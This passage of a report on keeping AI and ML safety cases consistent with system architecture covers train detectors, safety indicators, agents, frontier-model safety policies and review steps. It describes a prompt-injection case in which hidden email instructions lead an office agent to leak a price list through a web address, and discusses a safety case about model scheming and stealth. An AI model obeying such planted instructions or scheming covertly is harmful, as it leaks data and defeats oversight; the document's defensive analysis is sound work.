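The last result goes beyond Kokaly and colleagues' method. The program found the missing goal because the argument had one goal per alarm and the program could search the new design for alarms. A train manufacturer could similarly release an update for trains with a lidar-based checker and hold it back from those with radar. However, Murphy and colleagues designed the partial safety case themselves to demonstrate the method, and they call for further testing, ideally with engineers in industry. They also mention a procedure for ML components, but it works with only one argument template.

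*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how to regenerate the argument for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down if it detects raised radiation and stops if the radiation becomes critical. Engineers write the required properties, such as "the robot always stops in emergency mode", in a file. Whenever they save the file, a plugin checks the properties against a mathematical model of the robot and creates a GSN argument with one goal per property.

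The plugin updates the argument when the properties file changes. An engineer who changed only the robot's model would apparently have to save the properties file too, or the argument would still show the old results. The plugin covers only one of the two verification methods used for the robot, so engineers link results from the other by hand. They also manually add the tags that should later connect goals to monitors. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to estimate the cost of regenerating each item of evidence and use it to decide what to repair first, but so far they have built only the part for use during design. They leave learned components to future work.

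*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that can call other tools to create and maintain evidence for a predefined argument pattern. The paper reports preliminary experience with an automated valet parking system.

### Changes that nobody made

The weather, the landscape and the people near the track can change even when the train does not. To detect when such a change makes a claim false, engineers attach a *safety performance indicator* (SPI) to the claim, a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires SPIs (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*).

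*Lagging* indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents. *Leading* indicators, such as the number of images in which the detector was unsure, give an earlier warning. The train needs leading indicators because it rarely meets an obstacle. If the whole fleet met 100 obstacles a year, collecting the 299 encounters without a miss needed to support the 1% target would take three years.

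An obvious leading indicator is how often the checker signals an obstacle that the detector has missed. The train can record this without knowing what was really on the track. But look at what happens when version 6 replaces version 5:

| | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses, checker finds | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Both miss | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The indicator improves by almost half while the train becomes less safe. Neither channel can report an obstacle that both have missed, so the team needs another source of information, such as manual reviews of a sample of the recorded images or near-miss reports from track workers. The team should also break the indicator down by weather, because its rise from 5% to 11.25% in fog and snow would reveal the problem.

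Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use SPIs to adjust the confidence in a claim. They divide an opinion about the claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour and s against:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Their example is a component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and almost no uncertainty. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may have flaws. During operation, they divide the images into groups of ten. An image counts against the claim if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. One such image in a group of ten gives a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of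 0.17.

They then combine this opinion with the previous one. A group without violations raises confidence gradually, but a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. They made this harsher than ordinary Bayesian updating because a violation may need a quick response. To avoid constantly changing their response, they suggest acting only when a fall in confidence persists.

The trial took place in a simulator, where the software had access to the position of every cone. That information isn't available on a real train. Herd and Heinemann also assume that the groups of images are independent, although a cone hidden behind another may stay hidden from one group to the next. The thresholds may need extensive tuning in practice.

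An SPI can also be connected to the risk model behind a safety architecture. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) do this for an aircraft that taxis autonomously. Herd and Heinemann explain that this approach passes updated failure probabilities through the architecture to recalculate the risk of the whole operation. In the train example, field data showing that the checker misses more obstacles in fog would change the estimate for G1 as well as the claim about the checker. The calculation would still need a figure for how often both channels fail together.

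### Dynamic safety cases

A *dynamic safety case* is one that engineers or software keep updating with operational data. The idea dates from 2015, but Buysse, Tloul and colleagues report in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025) that practical applications are still scarce. They try it on collaborative robots, which work alongside people. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also describes safety assessment of deployed automated driving systems as conceptual and not yet operational.

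*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several obstacles to keeping a safety case up to date, including an overload of evidence from live systems, the computation needed to update arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards. Development processes can also conflict. In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on applying DevOps, a way of developing software through frequent updates, to autonomous driving. Car safety standards require thorough engineering processes, which can make it difficult to release updates as quickly as DevOps allows. Nouri and colleagues want companies to move quickly only where they can do so safely.

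An update in response to an SPI can also be dangerous. If the indicator shows too many misses at night, the developers may retrain the detector on night-time images and make it worse in fog. Such an update is a new change, so it needs the same impact analysis as any other.

### The safe.trAIn pipeline

The safe.trAIn project designed a process for repeating this cycle. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes three phases: development, safety assessment and operation. "MLOps" is DevOps for machine learning. Each stage of preparing data and training the model produces evidence for the train's safety case. The train can enter operation only after an independent assessment of that case.

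Zeller and Schnitzer explain which parts can run automatically. They refer to *Continuous Development and Safety Assurance Pipeline for ML-Based Systems* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2024) for the implementation, which uses the version control software Git.

| Evidence | How much can the pipeline do? |
|---|---|
| Checks of data quality, performance and robustness | Much of it runs automatically, but experts have to interpret some results |
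| Reviews of performance requirements, data sources and model design | People do the reviews, and the pipeline can generate some of the documentation |
| Completeness and consistency of the ODD | Experts follow a defined process |
| Speed on the train's own hardware | Engineers test the component on that hardware |
| Performance in real conditions | The train runs on a test track, or the detector runs in "shadow mode" during normal service |

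In shadow mode, the new detector processes live images but doesn't control the train. This would be a good way to try out version 6, since the team could compare its output with that of version 5 and the checker in all kinds of weather. Shadow mode wouldn't replace the joint test, because real obstacles are rare.

The pipeline regenerates only the evidence that someone has set it up to produce. If it contains a recall test but no joint test, it will produce a new report showing that version 6 misses only 3%, attach the report to G2 and pass. Adding the joint test would be easy enough if the team had recorded lidar data to match its camera images, but someone would first have to realise that G1 depends on that test.

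The other weak point is the return from operation to development. The train had no monitor for data drift, so the process lacked a demonstrated way to detect that the surroundings had changed. According to Fraunhofer's *safe train ai as train conductor on regional railways*, the participating TÜVs (German inspection organisations) prepared a conceptual assessment. This helps prepare for approval, but it doesn't show how long an assessor would take to approve the tenth version of a detector.

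### What people still do, and what they save

Software can follow links, compare versions, rerun tests and recalculate formulas, but people have to create the links, decide whether the old tests represent the new surroundings, and write claims about dangers that no existing claim covers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds a similar division of labour in other safety-critical fields, where monitoring can trigger new evidence and recertification but experts review the results.

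There is limited evidence that these methods save effort. Kokaly and colleagues' reduction from 48 units of effort to 28 relies on assumed effort values and a textbook example. The infusion pump and nuclear robot studies show that the argument can be regenerated, but neither compares this with updating it by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found maintenance was still largely manual, costly and error-prone, and that impact analyses tended to be too pessimistic.

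Even a perfect tool might not save much analysis time. If an engineer spends 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis, that is about 3% to 6% of a 1,700-hour working year. Repeating hundreds of obstacle trials on a test track could take far more time, so a tool would probably be most valuable if it showed which trials the team could safely skip. It would have to identify them correctly, because wrongly skipping a joint test would put version 6 into service, which is worse than spending a few hours on an unnecessary trial.

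## General-purpose models and agents whose architecture is not fixed

The train may get a new detector twice a year, but it keeps the same five components, each with one job. A *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, does many jobs, and its developer trains it without a particular final system in mind. An *agent* is a system in which such a model carries out tasks by choosing actions and using software tools, for example to search files or send email. The model performs most of the agent's functions, and an administrator can change the model's instructions and tools in minutes.

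### What a safety case can refer to

A component diagram of an agent might show little more than one large box, so for a safety case, "architecture" has to include everything that determines what the model can do and who can use it.

| Part | What it does | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Produces text and chooses actions | The supplier updates the model without notice |
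| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions for every task | Somebody rewords a sentence |
| Input and output filters | Block or report forbidden requests and answers | A setting turns them off for one group of users |
| Tool permissions | Determine what the model can read, change or send | An existing tool gains a new function |
| Human approval | Requires a person to agree to certain actions | Busy staff start approving without reading |
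| Deployment limits | Determine who may use the system, and for what | A second department starts using it |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that many applications depend on models that another company maintains, so the system's owner may not control the model version or be able to freeze the configuration it tested. The prompt, tools and retrieved documents also shape the model's behaviour. A test report for an agent therefore has to list all six parts, whereas the report of a recall test for the train's detector could list just the detector and the test images.

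Two tests of the same model may cover different systems. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its released models come with filters called classifiers, while some outside organisations test versions with reduced safeguards. A test without filters may show what the model is capable of, but not what a customer could get the released version to do.

### Cases built from evaluations

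One approach is to evaluate the finished model and argue from the results. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential scheme by Clymer and colleagues. In this scheme, the developer argues that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers support the decision to use it. The evidence comes largely from capability tests and *red teaming*, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

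This approach suits capabilities that are worrying wherever people use the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer can test for these before anyone builds a product on the model. But a capability alone isn't a hazard, because harm also requires somebody with the intention and resources to use the model's help, as Habli and colleagues point out. A claim that the model is safe therefore includes assumptions about its users, which should be stated separately in the argument.

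The evaluations are also getting harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. However, it found that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and its assessment was more subjective than it wanted.

### The BIG Argument

The BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) Argument puts the evaluation of the model inside a larger safety case. It has four kinds of module:

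- The *ethics* module weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, and asks who benefits and who bears the risk.
- The *system* module covers hazards, operating conditions and protections. It builds on SACE.
- The *purpose-specific model* module covers a model trained or adapted for one job. It builds on AMLAS.
- The *general-purpose model* module covers capabilities that could be dangerous in any use, and the safeguards against them.

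One or more system modules support the ethics module, and one or more model modules support each system module. A purpose-specific module can also rely on a general-purpose one, for example when a hospital adapts a language model to answer questions from its own guidelines.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the link between system and model with software that recommends doses of a blood pressure drug for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in dose can cause serious harm. The first version recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. To reduce this hazard, the developers changed the model's inputs and added a penalty for large dose changes during training, which lowered the figure to 8%.

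A company that rents access to a general-purpose model can change the prompt, filters and tools, but it usually has to ask the supplier to change the training. The BIG Argument shows where the two companies' safety arguments should connect, but not how to persuade the supplier to share its evidence. Habli and colleagues describe safety arguments for general-purpose models as at an early stage and call urgently for case studies of actual AI systems.

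### Reusable templates

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* provides more detailed building blocks. Its researchers reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. They then classified claims, arguments and evidence, and combined them into four patterns:

- *Discovery-driven evaluation* is for systems whose risks emerge during testing.
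- *Marginal risk* compares a system with an existing process when nobody knows the correct answers.
- *Continuous evolution* argues that a system is still acceptably safe after an update.
- *Threshold comparison* argues that a system meets several numerical limits, which may conflict.

To keep a safety case consistent with the architecture, it is most useful to distinguish two kinds of claim about what a system can't do. A *control-based* claim depends on something outside the model, such as a tool permission or a filter, while an *intrinsic* claim depends on the model's own behaviour, such as a refusal it learned in training. For example, a safety case might claim that an agent won't reveal salaries. If a filter blocks them, the claim should link to the filter and may still hold after the model changes. If the claim relies on the model refusing by itself, it must be reassessed for each new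 model version.

The researchers tried the marginal-risk pattern on a government pilot that evaluates tenders. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who normally score each bid. In a trial with 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it. The researchers conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

That conclusion goes too far. Two reviewers can agree on a bad score, particularly if polished writing impresses them both. The acceptance limit is also unclear. The researchers define it as a maximum difference of 5% between the two processes, but then compare it with the 2.8% itself. If the permitted difference were 5 percentage points, the AI could have raised inconsistency to 8% and still passed. Finally, the top claim mentions neither GPT-4o nor the prompt, so it would still look current if somebody replaced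 both.

### An office agent gets a new tool

Suppose a company's agent reads incoming email, searches internal files and drafts replies. An employee checks and sends each draft. The company then adds a tool for fetching web pages, so that the agent can look up suppliers' prices.

An agent can leak confidential data by fetching a web page, even though it appears only to be reading. For example, an incoming email could contain hidden instructions to find a confidential price list and include it in the address of a web page. If the agent follows them, its request sends the list to whoever runs the website, without any employee seeing a draft.

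| Claim | Support before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| No confidential information leaves the company without an employee's approval | The agent can't send anything itself | False, because a page request can carry information |
| A filter checks all outside text before the model reads it | The filter checks incoming email | False until the filter also checks web pages |
| The agent obeys at most 1% of hidden instructions | It resisted all 299 attacks in a representative test | Unsupported, because the test didn't include the new tool or any web pages |
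| An employee approves every email before it leaves | The agent has no permission to send email | True, but no longer enough to support the first claim |
| The agent can use only approved tools | Tool settings | True, because the company approved the new tool |
| The agent can't delete files | File permissions | True |

The claim about approved tools is the most misleading. It stays true however many tools the company approves, so it can't show whether the agent has become more dangerous.

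Some invented figures show how much the tool could matter. Suppose attackers send 100 malicious emails a month, the agent obeys 1% of them, and employees catch 90% of the resulting drafts:

Before: 100 × 1% × 10% = 0.1 leaks a month

After: 100 × 1% = 1 leak a month

Leaks become ten times as frequent, even if the new tool doesn't make the agent any more likely to obey. The supplier's evaluations of the model might all still be valid. A company using the BIG Argument would have to reopen its system module, and one using the continuous-evolution pattern would have to compare the agent before and after the update. Neither method guarantees that somebody will consider leaks through information hidden in a web address.

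The version check from the train example would flag the test report if the report listed the agent's tools. It could easily miss the first claim, which was true because the agent lacked a component. Engineers can't link a claim to a tool that doesn't exist yet, but they can give the complete tool list a version number and link the claim to that list, so that any addition prompts a recheck. The company could then restrict the agent to a few trusted websites or require approval for each request.

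### When one network replaces several modules

The office agent's tools and permissions are at least separate from its model, whereas a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model combines more of the system in one network. In a car, it takes in camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions and an explanation in words.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) developed safety case patterns for these systems and applied them to one called SimLingo. They were particularly concerned about user instructions. For example, a car told to reverse might do so without checking for pedestrians.

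Their method, RAISE, starts with the car industry's usual hazard analysis. They list nine situations, such as overtaking or waiting at an intersection, and consider what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. They then derive two GSN patterns, one used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other that it accepts adequate ones.

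Both patterns are necessary because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues want SimLingo to accept safe instructions partly so that it avoids collecting too many penalty points in the simulator. On a real road, refusing a safe instruction could also be dangerous, for example if a passenger noticed smoke and told the car to stop.

The patterns divide the argument by situation instead of by component, which makes sense for this design. A comparison with a conventional modular car shows which links a fully combined network would remove:

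| Claim | Component in a modular car | Component in a VLA-based car |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians | Perception module | The whole network |
| It predicts where they will go | Prediction module | The whole network |
| It plans a path that avoids them | Planning module | The whole network |
| It rejects dangerous instructions | Instruction checker | The whole network |
| It brakes when it receives a command | Brake controller | Brake controller |

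The first four claims no longer each have their own component. There may also be no list of detected pedestrians passing from perception to planning, so engineers can't write a safety contract for that list or count its errors. If the car nearly hits someone, engineers may be unable to tell whether the car failed to detect the person, predicted the wrong path or chose a bad response. As with the train's detector, retraining the network for one purpose means rechecking the claims about all the others.

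The written explanation doesn't restore these links. The network could describe a pedestrian correctly and still drive towards them, so the safety case would need evidence that its descriptions match its driving. Engineers can still test the behaviour of the whole car. Claims about separate components can also keep their links, so an independent checker like the train's would be especially valuable. SimLingo relies only on a camera, and its safety case applies to a simulator.

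### Should the case shape the model?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for the most advanced models mostly justify a system after its developers have built it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the argument that it is safe. A developer who argues only that testing revealed no unacceptable behaviour leaves out the decisions that should have made the model safe.

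Their alternative covers development, deployment and the period afterwards. To address the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon, they start with its training data. The developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge from such a large data set, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds further safeguards. It also records the remaining risk and who accepted it. This is a sketch, not a report on a model developed this way.

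Developers can reasonably reply that they can't list every hazard in advance, because they discover many of a model's capabilities only after training. An engine designer, by contrast, can calculate the stress on a blade before anyone makes it. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation methods are rigorous, and that Clymer and colleagues say their framework could also inform decisions about whether to continue training. Habli and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, considers using safety cases during development as well as before and after deployment.

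The criticism is more convincing for the system around the model. The office company could have assessed how the web tool would affect its existing claims before switching the tool on, without having to predict what capabilities would emerge from training.

### What Anthropic publishes

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy set fixed safety levels and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that they have contained particular risks. For the most advanced models, this includes arguing that training has not given the model dangerous goals, or that the model is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe autonomously. The argument is therefore partly about how the model was developed, as Feakins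 and colleagues want.

But Anthropic presents these arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't commit to meeting them if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, from February 2026, considers the models' capabilities together with the protections around them.

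These reports don't accompany every release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also promises either to keep its protections as described or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report, so a reader could wait months to learn that a filter had changed. In a proposal for regulation, Anthropic (2026) recommends that developers also publish a system card, a document about a model's properties and tests, whenever they release a model or add a major new capability. A customer's new web tool might not count as a model release or a major new capability.

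The evaluation organisation METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated R&D.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a more serious mismatch, which Anthropic disclosed in August. The company's biological weapons filters did not run for eleven months, until April 2026, on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have recorded flagged requests.

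Anthropic searched the exchanges with a model that flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but thinks similar gaps are now more likely to exist.

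The February report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". The report could describe the filters accurately, but they weren't active everywhere people could reach the models. A safety case for a general-purpose model therefore needs a list of every route to the model, with the protections on each. Engineers should check that list by testing each route with harmless requests designed to trigger the filters, because the documents may describe a filter that somebody has switched off.

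## Reviewing whether a safety case matches the system

An assessor has to examine the system as well as its safety case, because the document reads the same whether a filter works or somebody has switched it off. The safety case alone can be difficult to review. *LLMs as Judges* describes reviewers doing "industrial archaeology" to uncover the argument, and safety case authors who assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do.

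The six steps below draw on two sources to extend the earlier working test of agreement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve driverless road vehicles. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although Google DeepMind may have written it only as research.

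The review took six people about four person-months in total. Barrett and colleagues write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing. An assessor who finds a reason to stop should report it at once.

### Step 1: Fix the version

The assessor records the versions of the safety case, the ODD specification and every component. The assessor reads the component versions from the train itself, which would reveal a train still running detector version 4. Under the EU rules, software has to output its own version if the manufacturer can change it without replacing its label.

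For a general-purpose model, the assessor also has to establish the system's boundaries. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its memory, tools and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or across a company with about 185,000 employees.

Approval should stop if the installed version differs from the one in the safety case, or if the developer can't specify what the system includes.

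### Step 2: Trace claims down to components and evidence

The assessor starts with the top-level claim, then traces a sample of other claims to the components and evidence they depend on. Barrett and colleagues had trouble with the top-level claim because Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm". They had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

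A claim further down was that people under the company's default oversight can't cause severe harm. Google DeepMind described the evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy. The test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in deployment.

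A small sample can miss a problem. Suppose a safety case has 200 claims and 10 of them rely on outdated evidence. A random sample of 20 claims has a 66% chance of including at least one of the 10, and the assessor would need to sample 51 for a 95% chance. Automated checks can compare version numbers for all 200, which gives the assessor more time to read the reports. Some claims are too important to leave to random sampling, such as the one about obstacles that both the detector and the checker miss.

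Approval should stop if the top-level claim depends on a claim with no evidence, or with evidence that doesn't apply to the current version.

### Step 3: Trace protections up to claims

The assessor now starts from the train, picks some of its protections and looks for the claims about them. A reviewer doing this would notice that no goal mentions the runtime monitor.

The EU rules add a physical test, in which the authority simulates a fault in one unit and compares the vehicle's reaction with the manufacturer's hazard analysis. On the train, the assessor could disconnect the lidar. If the train carried on at full speed, it would be relying on a detector that misses 4% of obstacles. The safety case would need to justify that, and none of the claims so far covers a checker that has stopped working.

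Approval should stop if the train's safety depends on a protection that the safety case makes no claim about, or that doesn't react as claimed. An extra protection that the argument doesn't rely on is less serious, though it could still make the train stop needlessly.

### Step 4: Look for assumptions that nobody owns

For each assumption, the assessor asks who would notice if it became false. The answers for the train might look like this:

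| Assumption | Who would notice? |
|---|---|
| The lidar's window is clean | Maintenance staff, who inspect it every day |
| There are fences wherever the train runs at 60 km/h | The operator, who inspects the fences |
| Fog or heavy snow accounts for 10% of encounters | Nobody |

A safety performance indicator could track the weather, but somebody would still have to be responsible for acting on it.

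An assumption can also become false over time. Google DeepMind's safety case relied on the model lacking *situational awareness*, roughly an understanding of itself and its circumstances. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working to improve this ability because it makes AI products more useful, and they wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

Approval should stop if the top-level claim depends on an assumption that nobody is responsible for checking.

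### Step 5: Replay the last design change

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* notes that many major accidents follow a change, and that companies may lack procedures for managing changes or fail to follow them. The assessor can test the team's procedure by listing the safety case claims that the last change should have reopened, before looking at the team's own list.

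If the last change replaced detector version 5 with version 6, the assessor's list should include the claim about joint misses, which a team that repeated only the recall test would have overlooked.

Approval should stop if the team failed to reopen a claim that the change had made false or left without evidence. The assessor should then replay earlier changes too, since the team probably handled them the same way.

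### Step 6: Look for reasons the argument could be wrong

A safety case can pass the first five steps and still be factually wrong. Barrett and colleagues therefore looked for counterexamples to Google DeepMind's argument that a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. Neither incident required stealth, only faulty software with privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls.

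The reviewers first read the safety case separately, to avoid groupthink. They also recommend working out how the system could cause harm before reading the developer's analysis. For the train, a reviewer who did this might think of a person lying across the rails, while one who started from the test report might only check its arithmetic.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) groups doubts about published safety arguments into seven categories, which reviewers could use as prompts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for recording each doubt, including the claim it affects, the team's response and the remaining risk.

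Approval should stop if a credible doubt could overturn the top-level claim and the developer has neither answered it nor justified accepting the remaining risk.

### What the rules and standards require

Some rules and standards require a safety case, while others require only documents that a team could use to build one. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Rule or standard | Scope | Status | Safety case required? |
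|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50129 | Railway systems | Published standard | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published, voluntary | Yes, called an assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Published, voluntary | Yes |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless road vehicles | In force, amended in March 2026 | It requires a "safety concept" with supporting argumentation |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated road vehicles | Awaiting the end of an objection period | Yes |
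| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including safety components that use ML | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No, it requires technical documentation |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, including safety components | Duties for safety components in products start no earlier than August 2027 | No, it requires technical documentation |

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says safety cases have long been part of railway development because EN 50129 requires them. For AI, *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 both require an assurance argument.

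ISO/PAS 8800 connects the argument to the design in both directions. Loba and colleagues explain that the specification's process diagram links the argument to the work products of design, verification and validation. They also cite an interpretation of UL 4600 in which product development builds on the safety case.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 is the most explicit about checking that the safety case matches the system. Authorities must spot-check that the argumentation is understandable, logical and implemented in the vehicle's functions. They must also verify that the manufacturer has implemented the design and processes it documented. The manufacturer can hold on to confidential analyses but must let the authority inspect them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for automated valet parking and broadened the rules on arrangements with suppliers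 and other organisations, but did not change the spot checks.

The UN's vehicle regulators adopted international rules for driverless vehicles in June. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. A guidance document from November, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers how to structure the safety case.

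The AI Act's detailed requirements don't apply directly to trains or road vehicles, which have their own EU laws. Where the requirements do apply to a safety component, a *notified body* (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) examines the documentation and may get access to the data and the model. Locherer and colleagues argue that an assurance argument could connect the documents required by the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Without such an argument, a manufacturer could submit a risk analysis, a data description and a test report that are each correct but describe different versions of the product.

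### Who decides what is good enough?

The German project ExamAI held a workshop on auditing AI with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. Adler and Klaes report three problems that limit what an assessor can conclude:

- There are no agreed criteria for accepting an assurance case. Ideally, every auditor would reach the same verdict, but even a published framework for assessing safety cases explains only how to assess one, not when to accept it.
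- Auditors need to know both safety engineering and data science. Both fields are short of skilled people, and very few have extensive experience in both.
- Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in an argument, but Adler and Klaes cite work that found no plausible justification for using them to decide whether to deploy a critical system.

The EU vehicle rules illustrate the second problem. They require assessors to be competent in two car safety standards and able to link them to cybersecurity, but the list doesn't include machine learning.

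*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* explains that proponents of these techniques usually present an example with a plausible result instead of testing the technique in a controlled experiment. Barrett and colleagues didn't publish point estimates, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. They found it useful to examine the evidence this way, but the outputs weren't directly useful.

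Regulators could make verdicts more consistent by specifying more of the argument in advance. But Adler and Klaes, writing for KAN, recommend that regulators concentrate on the top-level claims. Lower-level requirements may not belong in a valid argument for a particular product, and they can restrict the design or add needless expense. For example, a rule that every driverless train must have a lidar would prevent manufacturers from using a better radar instead.

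The draft global technical regulation related to the UN rules is close to this approach. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it requires that a vehicle's driving behaviour not cause a collision but sets no numerical performance limits.

The case for more detail is that an auditor can check a specific requirement without evaluating an unfamiliar argument. Adler and Klaes acknowledge that checklists can be faster and cheaper. A regulator could also specify how to measure the top-level claim without prescribing the design. For the train, the regulator might define a miss and require both results for each kind of weather and a joint test of the detector and checker. Two auditors would then at least judge the same measurement.

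### Does a safety case mislead its reviewers?

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examined their role in approving safety-critical systems, and Leveson summarised the objections in a 2014 post to a system safety mailing list. The first was that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, leads authors to write incorrect safety cases and affects reviewers too.

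The second was expertise. A European regulator told Leveson that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand, so they accepted calculations showing that the systems would meet their targets. When Leveson asked how they could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, the regulator had no answer. Such a regulator couldn't carry out the third step above, which requires knowing which protections the system has.

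The third was resources. Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson therefore thought that a US safety case regime would lead to inadequate oversight, and that detailed rules based on past experience were more practical.

In the same discussion, a contributor who had worked on a rail project agreed about confirmation bias but thought it affected every kind of regulation. The safety case had helped that project keep track of its work over three years as people came and went. Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who certify civil aircraft didn't also suffer badly from confirmation bias. In the related thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor saw no systematic bias and reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime.

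These replies give reason to doubt that the bias is unique to safety cases, but they are personal impressions, and a bias that everyone shares would be hard to notice. Hobbs cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Accident statistics also don't establish whether safety cases make industries safer. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* examines Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. But drilling for oil is dangerous under any regulator, and Leveson warns in her 2014 posts against attributing differences between countries to their methods of regulation.

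One remedy is Leveson's suggestion that reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe, which Barrett and colleagues followed. This is a good reason to make the sixth step compulsory and to give it to people who didn't write the safety case.

### How many faults do reviewers find?

Engineers rely heavily on review, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Every participant in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) used review, and 63% had used arguments designed to defeat a claim. One participant thought the industry trusted peer review too much.

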